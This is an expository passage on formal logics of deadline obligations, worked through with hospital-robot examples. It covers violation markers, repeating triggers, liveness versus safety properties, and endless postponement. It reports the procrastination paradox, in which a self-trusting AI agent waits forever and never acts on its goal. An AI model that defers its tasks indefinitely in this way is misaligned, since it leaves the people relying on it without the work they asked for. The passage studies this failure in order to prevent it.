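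Chaining two deadlines is less reliable. If the medicine has to arrive before the round, and the round has to begin before lunch, it doesn't follow that the medicine has to arrive before lunch. Suppose the round begins at 11:00 without the medicine. The model records a violation at 11:00, but the round began before its deadline. Neither obligation requires another violation at noon, so it can be false that the medicine has to arrive before lunch.

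The chain holds if Viol, once true, stays true forever. With a single marker, though, the definition then makes every obligation true after the first violation, because no future contains a moment without Viol. For example, a robot that was once late with a medicine would have a duty to flood the pharmacy by noon. Separate markers for separate obligations avoid this, but the designer then has to add that a failure in either link counts as a failure of the whole chain.

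An agent can consistently be obliged to achieve p and to achieve not-p before the same deadline. A nurse may be required to have a window open at some time before 18:00 to air the room, and closed at some time before 18:00 to test the alarm. The two conditions can be true at different moments, so the obligations don't conflict as Op and O¬p do in standard deontic logic. For the same reason, two obligations with the same deadline don't imply an obligation to achieve both conditions at once. A robot that has to visit the pharmacy and the ward by 15:00 can visit them at different times.

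### The flaw and two repairs

The window example also shows a fault in the definition. If the window is open now, there is no future on which it has never been open, so O(open ≤ δ) is true for every δ, whether or not anyone wanted the window open. In general, ρ implies O(ρ ≤ δ), so under this definition a robot that has just knocked over a vase had a duty to knock it over, whatever the deadline.

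Dignum and colleagues found the same fault in a closely related definition, under which anything an agent is certain to achieve by the deadline becomes obligatory. The fault arises because both definitions describe the obligation only through its violations. Once a violation is no longer possible, neither distinguishes a duty the agent has met from no duty at all. This may not matter to someone who only counts violations, but if the hospital pays a contractor for each obligatory delivery, every unrequested delivery would also earn a fee.

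The four authors of the 2004 definition proposed to describe success as well. Besides Viol, the model gets a second marker, Ideal, for states in which an agent has done what it owed. One way to write the repaired obligation is to add a second condition:

¬E(¬ρ U (¬ρ ∧ δ ∧ ¬Viol)) ∧ ¬E((¬ρ ∧ ¬δ) U (ρ ∧ ¬Ideal))

The new part excludes any future in which ρ first comes about in time but in a state that is not ideal. The table shows whether the formula holds at the moment something arrives on the ward.

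| What arrives | Ideal in that state? | First part | Second part | Obligation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the medicine that the ward ordered | yes | true | true | yes |
| a newspaper that nobody ordered | no | true | false | no |
| the same newspaper, together with the ordered medicine | yes | true | true | yes, wrongly |

In the second row, the repair stops the newspaper's arrival from creating a duty to bring it. The third row shows that one shared success marker is not enough. The state is ideal because of the medicine, but the shared marker also applies to the newspaper, so success markers need labels just as violation markers do. Under the repair, "bring the medicine" also no longer implies "bring the medicine or a newspaper", because the second obligation would require the state to be ideal even if the newspaper arrived first.

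Dignum and colleagues instead kept the single marker and revised the definition of obligation. Their version requires δ to occur on every future, with no violation before it. If the agent achieves ρ in time, there is never a violation afterwards, and if it does not, there is a violation from δ onwards. They wanted failure, and only failure, to cause the violation. Under this definition, the obligation no longer follows from achievement alone, since an agent can achieve ρ and still have a violation on its record. But the definition handles one case less well than a success marker does. A robot that always brings a newspaper before the round and never violates anything satisfies every clause, so it still has an obligation to bring the newspaper.

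Their version also makes the achievement personal, in that the agent itself must bring ρ about, and doing so takes one step of time. They give the example of someone who has to write a paper's introduction but doesn't, so a co-author gets tired of waiting and writes it. Under the 2004 definition there is no violation, because the introduction exists, but under the personal version the first writer has not complied. A hospital might want the personal version for judging how well its robot works. But it would be a dangerous instruction for a planner, because the robot would have to bring a second dose even if a nurse had already fetched the medicine.

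The two versions also differ when the deadline has already arrived. When the round is beginning now, the robot complies under the 2004 definition if the medicine is on the ward now. Under the personal version it is too late to comply, because acting takes a step, so the robot violates the obligation even if the medicine is there. In both versions, an obligation to do the impossible is not a contradiction, but it is certain to be violated when the deadline arrives, so the designer has to check separately whether the robot can fulfil it.

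### Event deadlines and clock deadlines

The deadline "before the doctor's round" matches the purpose of the norm. If the round starts early, at 14:15, a medicine that arrives at 14:24 is late, although it would meet a 14:30 deadline. But an event may never happen, and the robot may not know when it will, whereas a clock time is certain to arrive and everyone can plan for it. The designer can use both by letting δ be "the round begins or it is 14:30". With a single violation marker, this is equivalent to a separate obligation for each deadline, so the earlier deadline applies.

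A relative deadline such as "within 30 minutes of a request" is harder to express because it depends on when the request was made. Dignum and colleagues treat the deadline δ as a plain statement and note that relative deadlines need a richer language that can refer to time explicitly.

Frank Dignum and Ruurd Kuiper had worked on such a language earlier, in *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines* (1997). They start from an intelligent agent's agenda, which they regard as a set of obligations with times attached. In their logic, an obligation can begin at a certain time or event, and the agent may have to meet it immediately, as soon as possible, before a deadline, or periodically.

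That work used discrete time, in which every moment has a next one. In *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*, Dignum and Kuiper (1998) used *dense* time, in which there is always another moment between any two, as with fractions. They showed that the discrete definitions don't work in dense time, and built a new branching framework that can express all the earlier types of deadline.

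Dense time causes trouble because it has no "next moment", so a designer can't define "immediately" as "at the next step", or write a 30-minute limit by repeating the operator "next" as Rong and Ding suggest. Actions also need a duration. Dignum and colleagues, whose agents achieve things in one step, point out that their own definition would have to change for this reason. They add that continuous time has one advantage, because a violation can be recognised before the deadline, once the agent can no longer meet it.

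In discrete time, "as soon as possible" can mean the first step at which the agent is able to act. If the robot is busy until 14:12 and can take linen to the laundry from then on, the linen is due at 14:12. In dense time there may be no first moment at which the agent can act. Suppose a door is locked up to and including 14:00 and unlocked at every moment after that. Whenever the robot goes through, it could have gone through earlier, so it always misses the deadline. The designer can avoid this by allowing a tolerance, such as "within five seconds of the door unlocking".

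The word "possible" needs a definition too, whichever kind of time the designer uses. A robot carrying urgent blood is physically able to drop it and fetch the linen. The norm should presumably read "as soon as no task with higher priority is pending". The due time then depends on the robot's other tasks, and the linen may never be due if urgent ones keep arriving.

### An alarm that keeps ringing

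Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, write a norm as a triple:

(c, φ, ttf)

Here c is the trigger, φ the required condition and ttf the "time to fulfil". If c is true and φ is not, an obligation arises to achieve φ within ttf. The hospital's delivery norm becomes (request, medicine on ward, 30 minutes). The ttf can be zero, as when a hotel employee has to see to it that the entrance is unlocked whenever a guest stands in front of it.

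This approach avoids the flaw in the 2004 definition. Obligations come only from norms, and no obligation arises if φ is already true. The model keeps two lists for every state, one of obligations in force and one of violations so far. Each entry records its norm and deadline. The deadline on a violation is useful later, for example when a teacher deducts marks for each day an assignment is late.

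A norm's trigger can be true more than once, and Hindriks and van Riemsdijk use two cases to show that this can mean different things. In the first, everyone has to leave a building within 10 minutes if the alarm rings. The alarm starts at minute 0 and keeps ringing. Because the trigger is still true at minute 2, a program that applied the triple again would compute a new deadline of minute 12, and at minute 9 it would compute minute 19. People could then stay inside for as long as the alarm rang, so the deadline has to remain at minute 10.

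In the second case, a person announces over a loudspeaker that everyone has to leave within 10 minutes, and repeats the announcement at minute 2. The second announcement arguably replaces the first and moves the deadline to minute 12.

The triples for the two cases look the same, so Hindriks and van Riemsdijk distinguish the cases by adding two relations between norms. If one norm *blocks* another, the second cannot create an obligation while an obligation from the first is in force. If one norm *cancels* another, applying the first removes the obligations that the second has created. A norm can also block or cancel itself. The alarm norm blocks itself, and the announcement norm cancels itself. The last column of the table shows the verdict on someone who leaves at minute 11.

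| The norm, applied again at minute 2 | Deadlines in force | Leaving at minute 11 |
|---|---|---|
| blocks itself (alarm) | minute 10 | late |
| cancels itself (announcement) | minute 12 | on time |
| does neither | minutes 10 and 12 | late for the first, on time for the second |

The third row suits cases in which each trigger should count. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk mention a driver who has two weeks to pay a 50-euro fine and receives a second 50-euro fine before the two weeks are over. Their model keeps the two deadlines separate, but it ends an obligation as soon as its condition is true. The condition therefore has to specify which fine is paid, or one payment would end both obligations.

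Both relations can also link different norms. For example, an obligation to prepare a lecture in time might cancel an obligation to finish a paper. The model does not allow circles, such as two norms that block each other, and blocking takes precedence over cancelling. According to Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, Dignum and Kuiper had recognized only half of the problem, because they let a deadline start only the first time its trigger becomes true, which works for the alarm but not for the announcement.

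Blocking lasts only as long as the earlier obligation does. Someone who leaves at minute 5 has met the obligation, so if they walk back in at minute 7 while the alarm is still ringing, a new one arises, due at minute 17. If the designer makes the obligation to leave end at its deadline, a person who ignores the alarm gets a new obligation soon after minute 10 and a second violation about ten minutes later. If the designer makes it persist past the deadline, it goes on blocking new obligations, and an hour inside produces one violation.

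Cancelling creates a different problem, because a deadline can be postponed forever. A teacher who tells children to be back in the classroom within 10 minutes, and repeats this every 9 minutes, never sets a real deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk rule this out in their model by requiring that every chain of shifted deadlines end. In practice, a designer has to enforce this requirement, for instance by allowing at most two extensions.

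Some of these problems disappear if the trigger is an event instead of a state. "The alarm is ringing" is true for as long as the noise lasts, whereas "the alarm starts to ring" is true once. In an example from *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a smoke alarm event starts a 300-second limit for calling the emergency services. But designers often want state triggers. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot programmed to guide patients through exercises. Under one of its rules, if the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after one minute. A resting patient is "not exercising" at every check. If each check restarted the minute, the next exercise would never appear, so the rule has to block itself from triggering again during that minute.

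### Why time has to advance

In a mathematical model, a clock deadline is certain to arrive only if the designer requires it. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk describe a run of the system as an infinite sequence of states, each with a time, and record a violation at the first state whose time is later than the deadline. Requiring only that the times never decrease does not guarantee that the run reaches such a state. Suppose an alarm starts at minute 0 and people must leave the building by minute 10. If the next states come at minutes 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, each halving the time that remains, the run never reaches minute 10. People can then stay in the building in every state without the model recording a violation.

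Hindriks and van Riemsdijk therefore require the sequence to contain a state later than any given time. They prove that, with this rule and finite chains of shifts, an obligation that is never met eventually leads to a violation, provided norms cancel only themselves. If other norms can cancel the obligation, it may disappear without a violation.

No physical clock slows down in this way, but software clocks can stop. Noumena Digital's *Time and obligations*, the documentation of a commercial platform for programming obligations, explains that the platform's clock stands still during a transaction, so a calculation that takes twenty seconds begins and ends at the same instant by that clock. This keeps the results of a transaction consistent, but a long transaction that begins just before a deadline can finish after it without the program detecting that the deadline has passed.

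### A checklist for deadlines

A specification should first state which clock counts. If the robot's clock runs two minutes slow, the robot arrives at 14:31 and records 14:29. The unit of time also matters. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes a program that translates rules with time limits into a formal language whose clock advances in units called "tocks". A long tock hides short delays, as counting in five-minute periods does.

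The designer then has to say which event the time is counted from. A nurse might type a request at 14:00 and send it at 14:01, and the robot might receive it at 14:03. If the trigger is an action that takes time, counting from its beginning gives a different deadline than counting from its end. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) counts from the end. It also distinguishes norms that require the agent only to start the required action in time from norms that require it to finish in time as well. Under "start within 30 minutes", a robot that needs 24 minutes to reach the ward may arrive as late as 54 minutes after the trigger.

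A fallback duty needs its own starting point. SLEEC is a language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, the kind De Sanctis and colleagues gave their exercise robot. An example SLEEC rule in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) requires a robot to examine a patient within 30 minutes of meeting them, or otherwise visit them within 5 minutes. The 5 minutes start when the 30 end, so the visit can take place up to 35 minutes after the meeting. A reader could easily think the visit is due within 5 minutes of the meeting.

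Because the time runs from the trigger, two rules can conflict on some days and not on others. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a care robot. One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes of a call for support. Another forbids it to open them within 30 minutes of a certain request, meaning at any point in that period. If the call comes at minute 1 and the request at minute 11, both periods end at minute 41, so a robot that has not opened the curtains by minute 11 can no longer comply with both rules. If the request had come at minute 10, the prohibition would have ended at minute 40, and the robot could have opened them at minute 41.

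Everyone needs to agree on whether performance exactly at the deadline is on time. Feng and colleagues, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, and Akaichi and colleagues all count it as on time, but they do not all date a violation the same way. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk record it at the first state after the deadline, while Feng and colleagues record it at a state whose time equals the deadline. Suppose the deadline is minute 30 and the log has entries at minutes 29 and 31 but none at minute 30. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the obligation is unmet but there is no moment of violation, so a fallback duty that should start at that moment never starts. The program should therefore add an entry to the log at every deadline.

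When a trigger can repeat, the designer chooses one of the three rows in the table above. In SLEEC, each occurrence of the trigger has its own deadline, and one response can satisfy several of them. That is reasonable for emergency calls, where one call is enough for two alarms, but a delivery norm has to name the ward so that a delivery to one ward doesn't count as a delivery to another.

Vague terms come last because they often hide several of the earlier choices. Feng and colleagues begin with the wish that a robot that dresses patients should finish promptly, especially when the patient is wearing little. Their rule requires the robot to *start* dressing the patient within 10 minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. The rule replaces "promptly" with a number and applies it to starting rather than finishing, so a robot that begins after 9 minutes and takes an hour complies but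 does not fulfill the original wish. A second limit, on the time from start to finish, would correct this.

Laws also set vague deadlines. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) analyses a provision of the Act that requires a public authority to investigate "without delay" if it has sufficient reason to think that a body it has approved no longer meets the requirements. If a designer turns this into "within 5 working days", a program can check it. But the number is the designer's interpretation, and a court may find that 5 days was too long in an urgent case. It is best to record the original wording and the reason for choosing the number alongside the rule.

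For the hospital's delivery norm, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which clock? | the hospital server's, in seconds |
| Counted from which event? | the server's receipt of the request |
| Is the boundary included? | yes: 30 minutes exactly is on time, and one second more is a violation |
| What does a repeated trigger do? | a reminder about the same order changes nothing, and a new order starts its own 30 minutes |
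| What do vague terms become? | "bring" means that the box is open at the ward's desk and a nurse can take the medicine out |

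## Checking whether the obligation can be postponed forever

Nobody needs the broken wheelchair on ward 6 today, so the hospital tells the robot to take it to the workshop at some time but sets no deadline. The designer writes this as O(F at-workshop). The robot has more pressing jobs every day, and a year later the wheelchair is still on the ward, but the robot has not broken the norm at any moment in that year.

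Broersen gives the example of an obligation to stop smoking at some time in the future. Whenever someone complains that the smoker hasn't stopped, she can reply that she will stop later, so she never violates the obligation. Most deontic logicians would agree that an obligation nobody can violate is not an obligation. Broersen concludes that an obligation to achieve something needs a condition δ at which failure counts as a violation. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk argue the same way about a seller who owes a receipt but has no deadline for handing it over.

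One objection is that an agent can make compliance impossible. A borrower who has to return a library book some day can burn it, and someone who has to shake the president's hand some day can cut off their own hands. Each violation happens at a definite moment, although neither obligation has a deadline. Broersen accepts the objection as valid but thinks most of the argument still holds. Nobody can destroy their own ability to stop smoking, so an obligation to stop still needs a deadline. Reading "return the book some day" as "do not destroy the book" would also be contrived, since a borrower who kept it on a shelf for forty years would then comply.

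Broersen suggests treating the burning as a violation of a further duty. A logic can include the rule that whoever ought to achieve ρ also ought to keep ρ possible, and the borrower breaks this rule by burning the book. The same rule forbids the robot to push the wheelchair down the lift shaft. But the robot can leave the wheelchair on the ward forever without breaking the rule, because the trip to the workshop remains possible every day.

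The other objection concerns how agents are designed. A designer may require an agent to divide its attention fairly among its goals, so that no goal waits forever. This requirement has no deadline, yet a badly designed agent violates it. Broersen replies that the requirement applies to the designer, and that the agent violates nothing because it cannot choose to have another design. Broersen recognises that this reply does not cover an agent that can rewrite its own program.

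### What a finite record can prove

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the general form of the distinction behind Broersen's argument. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a *property* as a set of such sequences. A property is a *safety property* if every run that lacks it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run with the property. It is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning can be continued into a run with the property.

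| Norm | Can a finite record prove a violation? | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never enters the operating area | yes, at the first entry | safety |
| The wheelchair reaches the workshop within 30 days | yes, at the end of day 30 | safety |
| The wheelchair eventually reaches the workshop | no | liveness |
| The wheelchair reaches the workshop within some number of days, which nobody names | no | liveness |
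| The robot returns to its dock again and again, forever | no | liveness |
| cold U delivered | yes if the box warms first, no if nothing ever arrives | a combination |

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The norm in the last row of the table splits into the safety property "the box does not warm before delivery" and the liveness property "delivery eventually happens". A designer can split each norm this way and give the liveness part a time limit.

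Their definition considers all sequences of states, including ones that the world does not allow. In some of these sequences, a book that burns on Monday is back in the library on Tuesday, so "the book eventually returns" is a liveness property even for a burnt book. If the designer's model has no transition from ashes to a book, the book can never return after it burns, and a monitor that uses the model can report a violation at that point. Whether an obligation without a deadline is breakable therefore depends on which continuations the model contains.

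The fairness requirement also fits this account. A program has a property if all its possible runs do, so an engineer can examine the program and find a loop in which one request waits forever. The usual way to prove that a program has a liveness property is to find a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of jobs ahead of the wheelchair in a queue. It therefore makes sense to require that a design do something "eventually", even though nobody can catch a robot violating that requirement by watching it run.

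It also follows that each delay can be permitted although endless delay is not. The robot may wait on day 1 because it can still go on day 2, and the same reasoning permits any finite number of delays. Only the trajectory on which the robot never goes breaks the norm, but every step of that trajectory is permitted, so a planner that checks its steps one at a time will not detect the violation.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, describe an errand that cannot be postponed forever. Someone has to buy milk on the way home and passes seven shops. They may skip any of the first six, but if they skip all six, they must stop at the seventh. An obligation to do something "eventually" has no such last opportunity.

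### An agent that always finds a better day

A robot could still take the wheelchair on day 1, but even some well-meaning agents never act. Suppose the robot has to send the hospital one report on corridor traffic, and the report improves as the robot collects more data. A report sent on day n is worth 1 − 1/n.

| Day of sending | Value | Gain from waiting one more day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
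| 2 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| never | 0 | |

Sending the report tomorrow is always better than sending it today, so a robot that compares the two each morning never sends it. No outcome is worse than never sending it. Planning further ahead does not help, because sending on day n + 1 is always better than sending on day n. There is no best plan, so a theory on which an agent ought to choose the best plan gives the robot no guidance.

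The agent has to accept a plan that is good enough. If the hospital accepts a value within 0.05 of the limit, the robot can send the report on day 20. Having a last possible day would also give the robot a best plan, but not always a useful one. If the robot has a service life of ten years and nothing else limits it, the best plan is to send the report on its last day in service.

### Delays that do almost no harm

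The problem can also arise when the time is limited. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a person wearing a device that passes an electric current through the body. In the version used in Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, the dial goes from 0 to 1,000. Each week the person may turn it up one setting for $10,000, but can never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel almost the same, so one more turn always seems worth the money. But the highest settings are agonising, and someone who reached them would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. The self-torturer intends to stop but keeps putting it off.

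Tenenbaum and Raffman add a case that involves risk. Suppose each cigarette has the same small chance of causing a dangerous mutation. A smoker who weighs that chance against the pleasure of one cigarette faces the same choice every time, so if one cigarette is worth smoking, every later one is too, and the risks add up. Yet it seems reasonable to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit, and the smoker cannot arrive at that plan by weighing each cigarette separately.

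Tenenbaum and Raffman explain both cases through *vague projects*, which have no definite point of completion. Writing a book takes many sessions at the desk, but no particular session is necessary. Someone who reads one more newspaper article before getting back to work will still finish the book. On their account, such a project requires a person to do enough over the whole period. It also permits the person to work on it at particular moments, even when something else would be more attractive and the session would make no difference. They accept that a pattern of activity can be irrational even though no single action in it is.

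Elson replies that these cases are versions of the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but if that were always true, a few grains would still be a heap. At some point removing a grain must make a difference, even if nobody can say where. In an example Elson takes from Richard Tuck, a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. No single stone makes the difference between having a cairn and not having one, so the shepherd sees no hurry to start, and by the afternoon it is too late to build it.

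The puzzle disappears when the numbers are exact. Suppose a cairn needs 15 stones, each stone takes 30 minutes, and there are ten hours until nightfall. The cairn is worth 200 units, and the effort of placing each stone subtracts 4. The shepherd should rest for two and a half hours and then build, for a total of 200 − 60 = 140. If he rested another half hour, he could no longer finish the cairn, so he should start then under the ordinary rule of choosing the best option each time. Elson argues that such a moment still exists when the quantities are vague, even though the vagueness hides it. In the same way, some turn of the dial is not worth $10,000, although it may be indeterminate or unknowable which.

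Tenenbaum and Raffman argue against any such turning point. If a turn is not worth the money as part of the series, it should not be worth the money on its own either. But in their example, a man with a bad back is offered $100,000 for a single injection that makes his pain imperceptibly worse, and it seems reasonable for him to accept, however bad his back already is. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, takes the middle position that advancing may be the better option every time and still sometimes not be what the self-torturer ought to do.

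A designer does not have to settle this dispute, because programs can usually work with exact thresholds, as in the second version of the cairn. But a program can reproduce the puzzle if it ignores small effects. Suppose the robot has a faulty battery with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching fire each day, and its planner disregards risks below 1 in 1,000, so every morning it continues deliveries instead of stopping for a repair. Over ten years, the chance of a fire is about 31 per cent. The planner should apply its threshold to the total risk over the whole period of delay, not to the risk of one more day.

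### An agent that trusts its later self

An agent may also wait because it is sure that it will act later. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent whose only goal is that it presses a certain button at some time. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, in which case it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. Its default is to press, and it waits only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good. It reasons as follows:

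1. Suppose I do not press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or wait again.
3. If I wait again, I will have found a proof that I press it eventually.
4. Whatever I prove is true.
5. So I will press the button in either case, and I can safely wait now.

The agent waits, and at each later step the same argument lets it wait again. It never presses the button, even though its goal is to get the button pressed, because each version of the agent relies on the next to do it. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

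The error is in step 4. If an agent's logical theory contains the principle that everything provable in the theory is true, the theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this strength that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so it proves everything, including that the agent will press the button. Fallenstein and Soares think the problem extends beyond formal proofs, because the informal argument requires only that the agent trust its later self enough. A system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities has almost the same paradox.

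An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot take step 4, so it fails to prove that waiting is safe and presses the button. But it also cannot approve an obviously harmless change to its own program if the new version would rely on proofs in the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Löbian obstacle*, after a theorem by Martin Löb, and discuss ways of giving the agent limited trust.

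One way to prevent endless postponement is a countdown. The agent begins with a theory T₇ that implies the soundness of a weaker theory T₆, which does the same for T₅, and so on down to T₀, which is ZFC. Waiting counts as handing over to a successor, so the agent can justify at most seven waits before it has to press. The countdown works like a deadline, but it also limits the agent to seven changes of its program.

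An infinite series of theories, each of which proves the next one sound, avoids that limit but can bring back the paradox. A note by Eliezer Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that all the theories in such a series have only *nonstandard models*, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). Even if there is a proof that the agent presses the button "at some step", the number of that step may be one of these extra "numbers", and the agent would never reach it however long it waited.

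In a more promising chain, each version trusts the next only about claims that some checkable fact holds at every time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". If such a claim is false, a finite record can show it, as with a safety property. "I press the button at some time" is not a claim of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares make an agent's goals fit this restriction by discounting later outcomes, so that everything after a sufficiently distant step matters very little. If each step of delay reduces the value of pressing by 1 per cent, pressing now is worth 1 and pressing at the next step is worth 0.99, so the agent has a reason not to wait. They left the search for a fully satisfying solution open.

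No hospital robot needs to prove theorems about itself to get into a similar circle. Suppose the evening scheduler leaves the wheelchair for the morning because the morning scheduler handles all remaining jobs, and the morning scheduler leaves it for the evening for the same reason. Each relies on a guarantee that only the other can make good. A limit on how often they may pass on a job, say seven times, breaks the circle. (In the puzzle of Professor Procrastinate the trouble is the reverse, since the agent expects its later self *not* to act.)

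### Deadlines that never arrive

Adding a deadline does not help if the deadline event never occurs, as when the doctor cancels the round. The problem is worse if the robot can prevent the event. For example, if the robot must report a fault before its next inspection, and inspections begin only when it signals that it is ready, it can put off the report indefinitely by not signaling.

Some obligations of this form are harmless. Broersen mentions the Dutch traffic rule that drivers must indicate before turning. A driver who never turns never has to indicate. The rule fixes the order of two events, so Broersen calls it a *temporal order obligation*. It becomes a deadline obligation only if the agent has no strategy for keeping δ from ever occurring, which is different from having no strategy for bringing δ about.

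| Event | Can the robot bring it about? | Can the robot prevent it forever? | Is it certain to happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon on 30 June | no | no | yes |
| An inspection that begins on the robot's signal | yes | yes | no |
| A yearly service that the robot can only bring forward | yes | no | yes |
| The doctor's next round | no | no | no |

The round passes Broersen's test because the robot cannot prevent it, but the doctor may still cancel it. In Broersen's logic, an agent has an obligation to achieve ρ before δ if it has no strategy that reaches δ without either achieving ρ or incurring the penalty. Since the doctor may cancel, the robot has no strategy that guarantees a round, so the definition is satisfied whatever ρ is. The robot therefore has a duty even to flood the pharmacy before the round. Broersen removes such results with a stricter version, in which the agent must also be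 able to reach δ without achieving ρ. But the robot cannot guarantee that it reaches δ at all, so under this version it has no obligation connected with the round, not even to deliver the medicine.

Fixing the time of the deadline avoids both results. Broersen writes D(δ, n) for the statement that, on every possible course of events, δ is true after exactly n steps and at no other moment. Then nobody can prevent, hasten or repeat the deadline.

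The designer should also run the test for groups of agents. If an inspection begins when either of two robots enters the dock, neither robot can prevent it alone, but together they can prevent it by both staying out. A deadline can also depend on the required act itself. In an example by Akaichi and colleagues, a patient has to sign her discharge form before the *scheduled* end of her hospital stay. If the deadline were instead her actual departure, and the hospital let nobody leave without signing, she could never miss it.

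### Remedies and what they cost

For the wheelchair, the hospital has several options:

| Remedy | The norm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed bound | Take it to the workshop within 30 days | The number is partly arbitrary |
| An event outside the robot's control | Take it there before the engineer's next visit | The engineer may come early, late or never |
| Milestones | Fetch the missing wheel by day 10 and deliver the wheelchair by day 20 | There are more obligations to write and monitor |
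| A rising cost of delay | Incur a penalty of 1 on the first day, 2 on the second, and so on | The hospital has to put all the robot's duties on one scale |
| A required chance of acting | Draw lots each morning, with a 10 per cent chance of having to go that day | Some wheelchairs wait a long time through bad luck |

The simplest remedy is a fixed bound. If the wheelchair is still on the ward after 30 days, the robot has violated the norm. Broersen uses a fixed bound even for a duty that mentions no time, Chisholm's example of a man who ought to go to the aid of his neighbours. He adds a condition "too late", which becomes true after n units of time, and admits that the original sentence doesn't specify n. The traffic report shows how arbitrary the choice can be. With a limit of 30 days, the robot sends a report worth 0.967. Extending any limit by a day would give a slightly better result,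 but the hospital has to choose one.

A bound also resembles the most common answer to the puzzle of the self-torturer, which is to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. White (2017) considers both this answer and Tenenbaum and Raffman's incomplete. A person who reaches the stopping point needs some reason not to revise the plan, because one more turn looks as harmless as before. A robot's designer can prevent the robot from changing the bound.

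If the engineer comes once a month, a wheelchair that arrives a day after the visit waits another month, so the visit is a better deadline than a fixed date. As with the doctor's round, the designer should add a latest date in case the visit never happens.

Milestones suit long tasks, in which a robot could otherwise do nothing until the end. Suppose a robot has to check 600 medicine cabinets in 30 days. A norm of 20 a day reveals a delay on the first evening. But it also makes each day's session compulsory, although no particular session is necessary, as Tenenbaum and Raffman point out about writing a book. A robot that checks no cabinets on Monday and 40 on Tuesday breaks the norm without endangering the result. A weekly target of 140 leaves more freedom but may not reveal a delay until the end of the week. Meeting the milestones must also complete the task. A robot 200 metres from the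 workshop that has to halve the remaining distance each day can meet every milestone without ever arriving.

A constant penalty for delay works well when the benefit of waiting shrinks. If the penalty is 0.01 a day, waiting for a better traffic report stops being worthwhile on day 10. For the wheelchair, the penalty has to grow. Suppose the trip carries a penalty of 8 for delayed deliveries, and the robot looks only one day ahead. With a constant penalty of 1 a day, waiting always looks better than going, so the robot never goes. If the daily penalty grows by 1 each day, it exceeds the penalty for the trip on day 9, and the robot goes. But a growing penalty eventually outweighs everything else. If the workshop closes for two months, the robot may afterwards leave a patient without medicine for the sake of an old wheelchair. A cap on the penalty prevents this, but a cap below 8 lets the robot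 wait forever again.

If the robot has a 10 per cent chance of going each day, it goes after ten days on average. The chance that the wheelchair is still on the ward after 30 days is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, and the chance that it stays there forever is zero. The robot does not have to compare going today with going tomorrow, so that comparison cannot lead it to keep postponing the task. But for the traffic report, drawing lots gives an average value of only about 0.74, because the robot often sends the report too early.

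The daily chance must not shrink too quickly. If it were 10 per cent on the first day and halved every day after that, about 81 per cent of wheelchairs would never leave the ward. Even 30 idle days would not show whether the robot is following the rule, so a monitor has to check that it draws lots and obeys the result. The hospital can add a fixed bound by having the robot draw lots for 29 days and requiring it to go on day 30 if it has not already gone. Only about one wheelchair in 21 would wait that long.

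## Finding the moment when the agent must act

If the wheelchair is due at the workshop within 30 days, the robot must make the trip by then but can choose when. The deadline alone therefore doesn't determine whether the robot must act on day 12. To derive what the robot must do at a given moment, the designer has to work out how much longer it can wait.

### The latest safe start

The *latest safe start* is the last state from which some strategy still ensures ρ before δ. A strategy fixes the agent's choice in every state it may reach, so it can include instructions such as "if the corridor is blocked, take the lift". Broersen's formula for this condition is true when the agent has a strategy for bringing about ρ while δ is still false, whatever anyone else does. Taken literally, the formula requires ρ at least one step before δ, although O(ρ ≤ δ) also allows ρ at the same moment as δ. The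 calculations below count arrival exactly at the deadline as on time.

A program can find the latest safe start by working backwards from the deadline. For a delivery due at minute 30, it uses three rules:

1. A state is safe if the medicine has arrived by minute 30.
2. A state at minute 30 without the medicine is unsafe.
3. An earlier state is safe if the robot has at least one action whose possible results are all safe.

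The program applies the third rule to minute 29, then to minute 28, and so on. Suppose the trip takes 10 minutes nine times in ten and 20 minutes otherwise, and the robot cannot predict which. At minute 10 the robot can safely leave, because even a slow trip ends at minute 30. At minute 11 a slow trip would end at minute 31, and waiting does not help, so the state is unsafe.

| Minute, with the robot still at the pharmacy | Chance of success if it leaves now | Best chance if it waits a minute | Duty if success must be certain |
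|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 100% | none yet |
| 10 | 100% | 90% | leave now |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | too late for certainty |
| 20 | 90% | 0% | too late for certainty |
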